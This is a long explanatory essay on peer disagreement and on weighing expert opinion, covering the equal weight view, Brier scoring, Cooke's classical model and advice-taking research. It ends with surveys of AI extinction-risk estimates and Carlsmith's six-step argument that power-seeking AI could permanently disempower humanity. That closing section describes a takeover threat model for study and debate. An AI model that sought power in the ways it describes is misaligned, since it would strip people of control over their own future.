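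Elga thinks the view has this consequence only if you count the people who disagree with you as peers, and that you often don't. Ann, for example, doesn't count her political opposite Beth as a peer about abortion, because she thinks Beth is wrong about related questions, such as whether humans have souls and how important rights are. In arithmetic, by contrast, people can judge a friend's reliability from her training and past results without relying on any view about the sum in dispute. People who disagree about the risks of AI often disagree about related questions too, as Ann and Beth do.

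If Ann thinks badly enough of Beth's judgment, Beth's disagreement should make her more confident. Suppose Ann's credence in some political claim is 0.6, and she thinks Beth denies 70 percent of the true claims of this kind and only 30 percent of the false ones. When Beth denies this claim, Ann's odds rise from 1.5 to 3.5, and her credence rises to about 0.78. Beth could make the same calculation about Ann, so a conversation between them could leave them disagreeing more than before.

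Elga acknowledges that the people we count as peers on controversial subjects tend to share our views. This lets Ann keep her convictions, but it seems to let her take only her allies seriously. She would also become more modest about details than about fundamentals. If an ally who agreed with her about souls and rights disagreed about a particular restriction on abortion, Ann would have to give the ally's view equal weight, yet she could stay confident about the much deeper questions that divide her from Beth.

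Elga's own argument about the horse race makes it hard for Ann to demote Beth in this way. Suppose that when they met as students, Ann had every reason to think Beth would judge moral questions as well as she would. They first disagreed about whether humans have souls. On the equal weight view, Ann should have thought she was as likely to be wrong as Beth, so she couldn't count the disagreement as Beth's mistake. The same was true of each later question. After twenty disagreements, Ann would have no more evidence that she was the better judge than a spectator has after disagreeing with a friend about twenty races.

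Ann can judge Beth less reliable than herself only if she already did so before they disagreed or has grounds that don't depend on their dispute. For example, Beth might have repeatedly got the medical facts wrong, or made confident predictions about the effects of abortion laws that turned out to be false. If Ann has nothing like this to go on, she is judging Beth's reliability by whether Beth agrees with her.

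Even if Ann set aside everything she and Beth disagree about, she would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and well informed, so she couldn't say she knew too little to judge Beth at all. But people with these qualities hold opposite views about abortion, so the qualities don't guarantee good judgment about it. That gives Ann some reason not to treat Beth as a proven peer, but it also gives her a reason to doubt herself, since she relies on the same qualities. Elga therefore shows that equal weight doesn't automatically require Ann to suspend judgment, but not that she is entitled to be as confident as she was.

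Equal weight may also seem to leave too little room for a person's own thinking. With 99 peers, Ann's opinion would count for only a hundredth of the total. Elga accepts this if the others really are peers and have judged the question independently. If 99 people judged a yes-or-no question independently and each had a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. It would be strange for Ann to prefer her own judgment, which has only a 60 percent chance of being right. Political allies rarely judge so independently, so agreement among Ann's allies should reassure her much less.

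### Deep disagreement

Ann and Beth may have a deep disagreement, one about principles or worldviews so fundamental that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, there is "nothing 'further down'" that could settle the matter. In a standard example, Marco was brought up to read the Bible as a reliable account of the Earth's origins and believes that the Earth is about 10,000 years old. Marie believes that it is millions of years old and that life evolved. Each rejects at least one premise of any argument the other offers.

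More evidence needn't bring them closer together. Suppose a laboratory dates a rock at several million years. Marie thinks this result is 100 times as likely if the Earth is old as if it is young, so her odds that it is old rise a hundredfold. Marco thinks God made young rocks that look old, so he considers the result equally likely either way, and his odds don't change. Dating more rocks wouldn't lead them to agree. Evidence often brings people with different priors together, but Marco and Marie disagree about what the evidence shows.

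Whether a disagreement is between peers depends on how well placed the people are to judge the question, and whether it is deep depends on how much common ground they have. Christensen and his friend at the restaurant are peers, but their disagreement isn't deep, because they would both accept a calculator's answer. Two philosophers who are equally good judges of ethics could have a peer disagreement that is also deep, such as one about whether rights matter in themselves. A deep disagreement can also involve someone who is much worse placed to judge the question.

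When a disagreement is deep, it is hard to find out which kind of case you are in. Marie thinks that Marco relies on a bad source, and Marco thinks the same of her. She has a stronger argument if she can point to successes that he also accepts, such as geologists' ability to find oil. If they agree on no such successes, neither can show on neutral terms whether the other is a peer. Conciliationists who require independent evidence of reliability before revising a view therefore don't have to tell Marie to move halfway toward Marco's view, but they also can't give her a neutral argument for her own method.

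### Why science may need people who hold out

Disagreement in science often lasts for years, and many philosophers of science think this is good. In *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin contrast this with the conciliationist's advice. Their main example is a dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic between Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led the COVID-19 response team at Imperial College London. They disagreed about what proportion of infected people would die, and whether severe restrictions would make much difference to deaths in the long run. Both were prominent experts, and they had much the same data, mostly from China and Italy. If they were peers, conciliationism required each to become less confident, but neither gave way.

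Ferguson said in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him. Cocchiaro and Trpin doubt that this was enough to justify standing firm. Many of the relevant papers had not yet gone through peer review, so it was hard to know what most epidemiologists thought, and the ones Ferguson knew may not have formed their opinions independently.

The case for keeping one's view when peers disagree is stronger if we consider the whole field. Philip Kitcher argues that a community whose members pursue different approaches does better than a uniform one. Suppose ten teams are looking for the cause of a disease. If all ten pursue the most promising hypothesis, they have a 70 percent chance of success. If two of them switch to a less promising rival, the other eight still have a 68 percent chance, and the two have a 30 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the field's chance of finding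 the cause rises to about 78 percent.

Kevin Zollman's computer models show how a field can give up on a good idea too soon. Researchers in these models use whichever of two methods they currently think is better and learn from one another's results. A few unlucky early results can persuade everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Researchers who start out very confident in the unpopular method test it for longer, so the field is more likely to discover that it works. But if researchers are too stubborn and share too few results, they can stay divided long after the evidence should have settled the question.

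These benefits depend on what researchers work on, not directly on what they believe. In the example, all ten teams could agree that the rival hypothesis is probably false, and two could test it anyway. They may even have selfish reasons to do so. If ten equally good teams pursue the favourite, each has only a 7 percent chance of making the discovery first. A team would do better working alone on the rival if that gave it a 20 percent chance of success. Michael Strevens argues that scientists who want credit spread themselves across research programmes in this way. The researchers in Zollman's models need strong opinions only because they must use the method they think best.

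Cocchiaro and Trpin think that standing firm makes more sense when researchers expect to gather more evidence, because early agreement could end a useful line of inquiry. They think conciliating makes more sense when no new evidence is likely, as when two friends disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover. They therefore suggest that Giesecke and Ferguson may have been rational to stand firm.

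That seems right about their research, but both men were also advising the public and governments. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite an evaluation that found stricter measures would have significantly reduced the harm the pandemic did to people in Sweden. If a government adopts a policy because one expert refuses to give way, people may be harmed before anyone learns that the expert was wrong. Even if Giesecke's persistence could benefit science, that was no reason for a minister to think his estimate was accurate.

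### Defending a theory without believing it

Researchers may be able to conciliate in their beliefs while still defending their own theories in their work. Will Fleisher calls the attitude this requires "endorsement". A researcher who endorses a theory builds her research on it and defends it against objections because she thinks this will help the inquiry, but she doesn't have to believe it. She might spend ten years developing a theory in which her credence is only 0.3. Sanford Goldberg similarly suggests that philosophers can defend views on which they only speculate. In his sense, to speculate is to think that a view is more likely true than false, but that the reasons for it are too weak to justify believing it.

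Goldberg's suggestion works best when there are only two main positions. If five theories of free will each deserve a credence of 0.2, no philosopher should think her own is more likely true than false. Endorsement doesn't have this problem, because a theory with a low probability can still be worth developing.

In *How to endorse conciliationism* (2021), Fleisher applies the same idea to the self-defeat objection. Conciliationists can go on defending their view in journals and at conferences while admitting that their peers' disagreement keeps them from believing it. Apollo could then answer Tom, who told him that a credence of 0.5 was too low to defend the equal weight view in public. But Apollo also has to decide how confident to be that the player will play, and endorsing a theory for the sake of research doesn't settle that.

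Endorsement also creates practical problems. A researcher who spends a career defending a theory will find it hard not to believe it, and one who has promised results to a funder has little reason to mention her doubts. Listeners usually assume that people believe what they argue for, so an expert who publicly endorses a theory without saying how likely she thinks it is can seriously mislead them.

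Her colleagues may be misled too. Suppose ten researchers all have a credence of 0.8 in one hypothesis, but four of them defend its rival so that someone will test it properly. An outsider who counted the papers on each side would think the field was almost evenly split, and might settle on 0.6. Researchers who want to learn from one another's opinions therefore need to know what their colleagues believe as well as what they defend. They could report their credences separately from their arguments, perhaps anonymously, so that they can be honest about a theory's chances without weakening the case for it.

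## How peers are identified in practice

Even if researchers report exactly what they believe, their colleagues still have to decide whose opinions to trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could justifiably trust one of two rival experts over the other. He considers five sources of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
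- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman writes about novices, who have no opinions on the subject or too little confidence in their opinions to use them. Experts can judge each other more directly. According to Philip Kitcher, scientists use their own opinions about a subject to decide how much authority a colleague has. But someone who accepts Independence can't judge a colleague using the reasoning that the colleague disputes. On the disputed points, two experts are therefore in much the same position as novices, although they share more undisputed knowledge.

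### Arguments, numbers, credentials and interests

Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. A novice watching a debate usually can't check the arguments, but might notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this is some sign of greater expertise, but it is a weak sign, because a novice can't easily tell a good answer from an irrelevant one, and lawyers pay well for witnesses who sound convincing.

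Counting the experts on each side seems easier, but people who simply adopt a teacher's opinion add nothing to it, as with Cohen's contemporaries at Oxford and Harvard. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to work out when a second opinion does add something. If experts X and Y both accept a claim, their opinions together multiply the odds that it is true by:

(chance that X accepts it if true / chance if false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if it is true / chance if it is false)

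The first ratio measures the value of X's opinion alone, and the second measures what Y's opinion adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing, even if Y doesn't always follow X.

Suppose X accepts 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, so X's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4. If Y agrees with X 40 percent of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the odds still go up fourfold when both accept the claim. But if Y checks X's reasoning, and agrees 90 percent of the time when X is right and 30 percent when X is wrong, the odds go up twelvefold. Someone who began with a probability of 0.5 should move to 0.8 in the first case and about 0.92 in the second. Y can learn of a claim from X and still add evidence for it, provided that Y would have caught some of X's mistakes.

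The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts' opinions are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in one field often learn from the same few colleagues. He thinks a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and think more independently. For example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists just by outnumbering them.

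Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the examiners' methods and accept what the examiners regard as the basic facts. A doctorate can show that someone is competent by the standards of a field, but not that those standards are good. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. That can't apply to every field, since astronomers predict eclipses far better than novices do. But it is a good reason to check how well a field's experts have predicted things before relying on their credentials.

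Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies funded studies of their most promising drugs. An interest is a reason to give an expert's opinion less weight, but it doesn't show that the expert is wrong, and it doesn't help an outsider choose between two experts who both have one. If everyone in a field exaggerates their evidence to attract funding, an outsider won't discover this by comparing one member with another.

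### Scoring a track record

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because esoteric claims can later become easy to check. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see. Someone who keeps answering such questions correctly probably knows something other people don't, especially if the questions have so many possible answers that lucky guesses are unlikely. Novices then also have some reason to trust the people this expert trains or recommends.

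One day's weather can't show whether a forecaster was right to give a 70 percent chance of rain. One way to judge her forecasts is by their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days when she says 70 percent. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

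Suppose three people forecast the same 20 events, ten of which happen:

| | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 50% for all 20 | 10 of the 20 happened | 0.25 |
| Omar | 80% for ten, 20% for the other ten | 8 of the first ten happened, and 2 of the others | 0.16 |
| Lena | 95% for ten, 5% for the other ten | 8 of the first ten happened, and 2 of the others | 0.18 |

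Maya is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help predict which events will happen. Omar is also perfectly calibrated, and he can separate likely events from unlikely ones, which improves his score by 0.09 over Maya's. Lena separates them just as well but is overconfident, which worsens her score by about 0.02. She still does better than Maya, so good calibration alone doesn't make someone the better judge.

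The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Omar thinks an event has an 80 percent chance, he can expect a penalty of 0.16 if he says so and 0.18 if he exaggerates to 95 percent. But scores are comparable only if people answer the same questions, or equally hard ones. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, someone who always forecasts a 1 percent chance of rain will have a Brier score of about 0.01 without any skill.

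### How much data a ranking needs

The most direct test of whether two people are peers is how often each is right when they disagree. Suppose you are right in six of your first ten disagreements with a colleague. This is very weak evidence that you are the better judge, because two equally good judges would split ten disagreements at least that unevenly about 75 percent of the time.

To tell a forecaster who wins 60 percent of disagreements from an equal, you need about 190 disagreements that have been settled. This assumes a test that wrongly declares equals to be unequal 5 percent of the time and detects the better forecaster 80 percent of the time. The calculation is:

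((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent. If the better forecaster won 70 percent of disagreements, 47 disagreements would be enough to detect the difference, but if she won only 55 percent, you would need about 780.

The two people also have to answer many more than 194 questions, because they will agree on most of them. If one is right 86 percent of the time, the other is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 28 percent of yes-or-no questions. They would need nearly 700 questions to produce 194 disagreements, which would take 13 years at one question a week. Very few experts have a record that long, so most claims that two of them are equally reliable, or that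 one is better, rest on weaker evidence.

A record of past disagreements can give you some reason to favor one person's judgment before the result is statistically significant. A record of 60 wins to 40 is about 7.5 times as likely from someone who wins 60 percent of disagreements as from an equal. A record of 6 to 4 is only 1.2 times as likely, so it should hardly change the weight you give your colleague. People who become known for a few impressive predictions may just have been lucky. If 100 people each guess ten coin tosses, about one of them will get at least nine right.

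A safer way to use short records is to average the opinions of several people who have done well. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the decision researcher Jack Soll describes ranking forecasters by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. The ten best were more accurate together than the whole crowd, and accuracy fell as more people joined them. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) recommends such a group as a compromise between following the best person and averaging everyone.

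### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts often need experts' estimates long before they could collect such a record. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke set out a method known as the classical model, which gives experts a short test first:

1. The analyst writes a set of test questions from the experts' own field, usually ten or more. The analyst knows the answers or will soon find them out, but the experts don't know them.
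2. For each question, every expert gives three figures. They think the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the first, a 50 percent chance of being below the second and a 95 percent chance of being below the third.
3. The analyst counts how many true values fall into each of the four ranges that these figures create. In the long run, a well-calibrated expert would have 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of them in the four ranges. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck.
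4. The analyst gives each expert an information score, which is higher the more narrowly they concentrate their probabilities compared with an even spread over the whole plausible range.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, drops anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.
6. The experts answer the real questions in the same form, and the analyst averages their probabilities using these weights.

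Here is how two experts might do on ten test questions, if the second has an information score twice as high as the first's:

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5% figure | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% figures | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% figures | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% figure | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
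| Weight before rescaling | 0.68 | 0.004 |

Six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that the confident expert thought were 90 percent likely to contain them. Even without a cut-off, the cautious expert would get more than 99 percent of the total weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores rarely differ by more than a few times, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration.

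Researchers have tested whether these performance weights do better than equal weights on questions not used to set them. The answers to the real questions seldom become known, so they usually set the weights with some of the test questions and test them on the rest. When Robert Clemen (2008) tried this on 14 studies, performance weights did better in nine, which would happen by luck about a fifth of the time. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 later studies, setting the weights with 80 percent of the test questions in each. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33, judged by calibration multiplied by information.

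Colson and Cooke's results are good evidence that a short test can help, but this conclusion depends on how the scores for calibration and for narrow ranges are combined. Equal weights were better calibrated on the questions outside the test, while performance weights scored higher overall because they gave much narrower ranges. An analyst who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might reasonably still prefer equal weights.

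Ten questions are also too few to measure calibration precisely. Perfectly calibrated experts would get calibration scores spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so one could score 0.9 and another 0.1 by chance. If their information scores were the same, the first would get nine times the weight of the second. The test is useful only if the skills it measures matter for the real question. An expert who knows last year's sea levels well may be no better than her colleagues at estimating sea levels in 2100.

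### When the answer is decades away

If a question won't resolve for decades, researchers can't score today's forecasters against the outcome, but they can score them on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2021) propose asking two groups of skilled forecasters the same question and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and reason well, their best strategy is to try to find the right answer themselves. Karger and colleagues also tested the method on questions that could be resolved, and it produced forecasts about as accurate as rewarding people for accuracy did.

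That result suggests that the method can motivate people to think carefully, but it doesn't show that people who score well on a distant question are right about it. Suppose the evidence supports a 1 percent chance of some disaster by 2100, but both groups rely on the same mistaken argument and settle on 10 percent. Everyone who says 10 percent gets a perfect score, and the one person who noticed the mistake and says 1 percent gets a penalty. If she understands her colleagues, she can avoid the penalty by saying 10 percent too. A high score shows that someone knows what other forecasters think, which may be useful in a debate, but the forecasters' shared errors don't affect the score.

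The other main way to identify peers is to rely on people's records on shorter-term questions. This measures accuracy about the world, but only on those questions. Someone who is good at forecasting next year's elections has shown that she weighs evidence carefully and knows how confident to be, but not that she can judge slow changes with no close precedent, for which she gets little feedback. Nobody will know for a long time how closely the two abilities are related.

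### How far people actually move

Even if two people know they are equally reliable, they rarely give each other's opinions equal weight. Psychologists study this by asking someone to estimate a quantity, showing them another person's estimate, and letting them revise their own. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance they move:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

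If you guess that two cities are 100 miles apart, learn that someone else said 200, and change your answer to 140, you have given the advice a weight of 0.4.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39 percent of the way from their own estimate toward the adviser's. When the experimenters didn't indicate how good the adviser was, people moved 38 percent of the way, or 36 percent after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. They moved 48 percent if the description suggested that the advice was good and 32 percent if it suggested that the advice was poor. With neutrally described advisers, they moved further on uncertain or subjective questions (55 percent) than on questions with one definite answer (35 percent).

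Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out what the weight should be if both people's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low. It depends on each person's error variance, which is their average squared error:

best weight for the advice = your error variance / (your error variance + the adviser's error variance)

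The best weight to give an adviser's estimate is one half if the two of you are equally accurate, and three quarters if your error variance is three times the adviser's. A weight below one half is therefore not always a mistake. *Context of advice* points out that in one experiment the advice came from a random number generator, so people should have ignored it.

If you moved 39 percent of the way toward an equally accurate adviser's estimate every time, you would reduce your error variance by 48 percent, nearly as much as the 50 percent from moving halfway. But 39 percent is an average, and people treat individual pieces of advice very differently. Bednarik and Schultze report four experiments by Soll and Richard Larrick in which people chose one of the two estimates in nearly half of all cases and averaged them in only about 20 percent. If you ignored half the advice you received and gave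 the other half a weight of 0.78, your average weight would still be 0.39, but your error variance would fall by only 17 percent.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response overall. They counted any movement toward the advice, however small, as a compromise unless the person adopted it fully. People seldom adopted the advice fully, and in some studies they ignored it more often than they compromised.

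Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. Students estimated the calories in 20 foods, saw five other people's estimates for each, and could then revise their answers. Their average error fell from 91 calories to 76, but it would have been 55 if they had averaged all six estimates. They kept their first answer 52.5 percent of the time. Their revised estimates were about as accurate as the average of two random opinions, which had an average error of 74 calories.

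A second group of students saw six estimates for each food but weren't told what the food was. They felt less confident, but their average error was only 66 calories. Knowing the food led the first group to form their own opinion, and they seem to have given it too much weight. In a second study, people who knew the food did worse even though nobody asked them for a first estimate.

In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, people averaged estimates when combining two other people's opinions, but often ignored the other person's estimate when one of the two was their own, even though they had received the same feedback about accuracy in both cases. So people apparently know how to combine opinions, but often don't when one of the opinions is their own.

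People may have a good reason to discount advice from strangers. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that the participants also have to live outside the laboratory, where trusting people too much can do them serious harm. This is a weaker reason to discount advice from a colleague whose honesty and competence you don't doubt.

These results don't transfer exactly to peer disagreement. The participants were estimating quantities, so an answer between two estimates could easily be correct, unlike $44 in the restaurant case. Their advisers also made partly independent errors, whereas peers who share the same evidence tend to make the same errors and so gain less by averaging. But if the peers are equally accurate, neither has a reason to give their own answer more than half the weight.

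### What to do without a test

Most people who disagree have neither a scored record nor test questions, and no realistic prospect of getting either. In *Practicing Conciliation*, Hartley (2021) works out that applying the equal weight view properly in everyday life would require a ledger of other people's credences, with each person's name and expertise and the date. Hartley concludes that this is too demanding for normal use and suggests using a computer to help or following simpler rules of thumb.

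Starting from equal weights is a sensible rule of thumb, because the Brier penalty for the average of two credences is never higher than the average of their penalties. Suppose your credence is 0.2, your colleague's is 0.8, and you have no idea which of you is the better judge. Picking one credence at random gives an expected penalty of 0.34, while averaging them gives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the claim is true. Averaging has this advantage even if the two of you tend to make the same mistakes.

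You also have to be much better than someone else before averaging with them makes your estimate less accurate. On Bednarik and Schultze's assumptions, averaging two estimates improves on your own unless the other person's error variance is more than three times yours. People with similar training and information will rarely know that the gap is that large. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times, so a moderate difference in ability matters more when you share more sources.

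If you have evidence of a difference, you should use it. *Evaluating expertise* distinguishes judging experts by their past accuracy from judging them by the qualities that make experts accurate, which you can do when there is no record. For example, you might know that your colleague has read the key papers while you have read only summaries, or that her income depends on the answer. It helps to decide how much such things matter before you learn what she thinks, since afterwards it is tempting to notice only the ones that favour you. Matheson thinks no general formula can combine them, because their importance depends on the question.

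Matheson also warns against giving a disagreement too much weight just because it is new. If nine people you respect agree with you and a tenth doesn't, you should count all ten, making allowance for any who got their opinions from one another. That one disagreement should then move you much less than it would if you and the dissenter were the only people who had considered the question.

To avoid favouring your own opinion, you could write down everyone's credence, including yours, without names, and ask someone with no view on the question to combine them. You and the person you disagree with could also look for questions that will resolve in the next year or two and that your main disagreement leads you to answer differently. A few answers won't establish which of you is the better judge, but they can show that one of you was wrong about something the larger disagreement depends on.

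## What experts and forecasters estimate about AI risk, and what happened when they compared reasons

Researchers have tried several of these methods on disagreements about the chance of a catastrophe from AI. They have scored forecasters on short-term questions, paid people to persuade one another, and asked opponents to look for events that would show which of them was wrong. Expert estimates of the risk differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1 percent. But people who give such estimates are often answering different questions, and some of the apparent disagreement disappears once the questions match.

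### What the probabilities are about

Some surveys cover disasters far smaller than extinction. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among AI experts and 70 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-term questions. Members of the public put it at 35 percent.

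The institute also asked about a catastrophe that AI directly causes, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. It wanted this probability for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave these answers:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
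|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who held all six of these views could honestly tell one journalist 0.08 percent and another 10 percent. Two people could also agree on every number in the table and have different overall probabilities because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Suppose both expect progress to be either rapid or slow. If one gives the rapid scenario a 25 percent chance, her overall probability of this catastrophe by 2100 is 4 percent. If the other gives it a 75 percent chance, his is 8 percent.

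The panel's written reasons show two other sources of disagreement. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt new safety rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The forecasters also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Some thought AI would soon be so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a war or pandemic without it, while others treated wars and pandemics as separate risks.

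Surveys also differ in whether they ask only about extinction. The research group AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A future in which people live comfortably but AI systems permanently make every important decision might count as disempowerment, though not as extinction. Someone who puts extinction at 4 percent and permanent disempowerment without extinction at 16 percent should give AI Impacts an answer of 20 percent.

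The word "catastrophe" can also mean something much less severe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study from late 2025 in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

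Even allowing for the definition, these figures are hard to reconcile with the institute's. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16 percent chance by 2031. By contrast, if 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. The MIT experts may have counted a single event under several categories, or they may have been thinking mainly of harm to democracy and privacy, which the institute's question leaves out.

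Matching the questions can also make a disagreement look larger. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The panel's question covered a less severe outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity, and a longer period, up to 2050. The median expert gave that only a 5 percent chance, even with rapid progress, so if Hubinger agreed with the panel, his figure would be well below 5 percent.

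### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of its survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants who had published in leading AI venues. The most general question about extinction or disempowerment set no date, and 1,321 participants answered it. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

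The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Half the researchers said 5 percent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent. A journalist could accurately report either that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at about 1 in 20 or that the average estimate is about 1 in 6.

AI Impacts collected the most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median can double like this even if hardly anyone changes their mind, because people tend to answer in round numbers. It can jump from 5 to 10 percent when the share who say 10 percent or more goes from just under half to just over half. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the researchers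 gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. In 2023, the share giving at least 10 percent was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording.

These researchers don't represent everyone who works on AI. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. People at the companies that build the most advanced systems were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to build its list. The answers were nearly two years old by the time they were published.

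Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. The researchers in the 2024 round gave a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098, even though machines that were better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job. If wording can shift a date by 56 years, we shouldn't read much into the difference between a 5 and a 10 percent chance of extinction.

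The choice of whom to ask can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the extinction question before it began. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The wording was slightly different and the event took place more than two years after the 2023 survey, but people who spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are also likely to be more worried than most.

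A person can think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the long run and still worry more about the deepfakes people are already making. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most.

### Giving people the same argument

People who disagree about AI risk may simply have come across different arguments. One way to find out is to give them the same one. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps and gave a probability for each, assuming that the earlier steps were true:

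1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them carry those plans out (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem worth using (40 percent).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
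5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Several reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.00002 percent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, estimated more than 77 percent. Both had read the same argument and were estimating the probability of the same outcome by the same date, so differences in definition can't explain the gap.

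Multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes the reviewers' disagreement look more extreme than it is at any single step. A reader who gives each of the six steps a 90 percent chance gets 53 percent overall, while one who gives each 50 percent gets 1.6 percent. At 10 percent a step, the total is 0.0001 percent. Dividing an argument into many steps can also push the total down, because people hesitate to put any one step close to 100 percent and may overlook other routes to the same outcome. But going through the steps lets two people find out where they differ, which they can't do by comparing only their totals of 5 percent and 77 percent.

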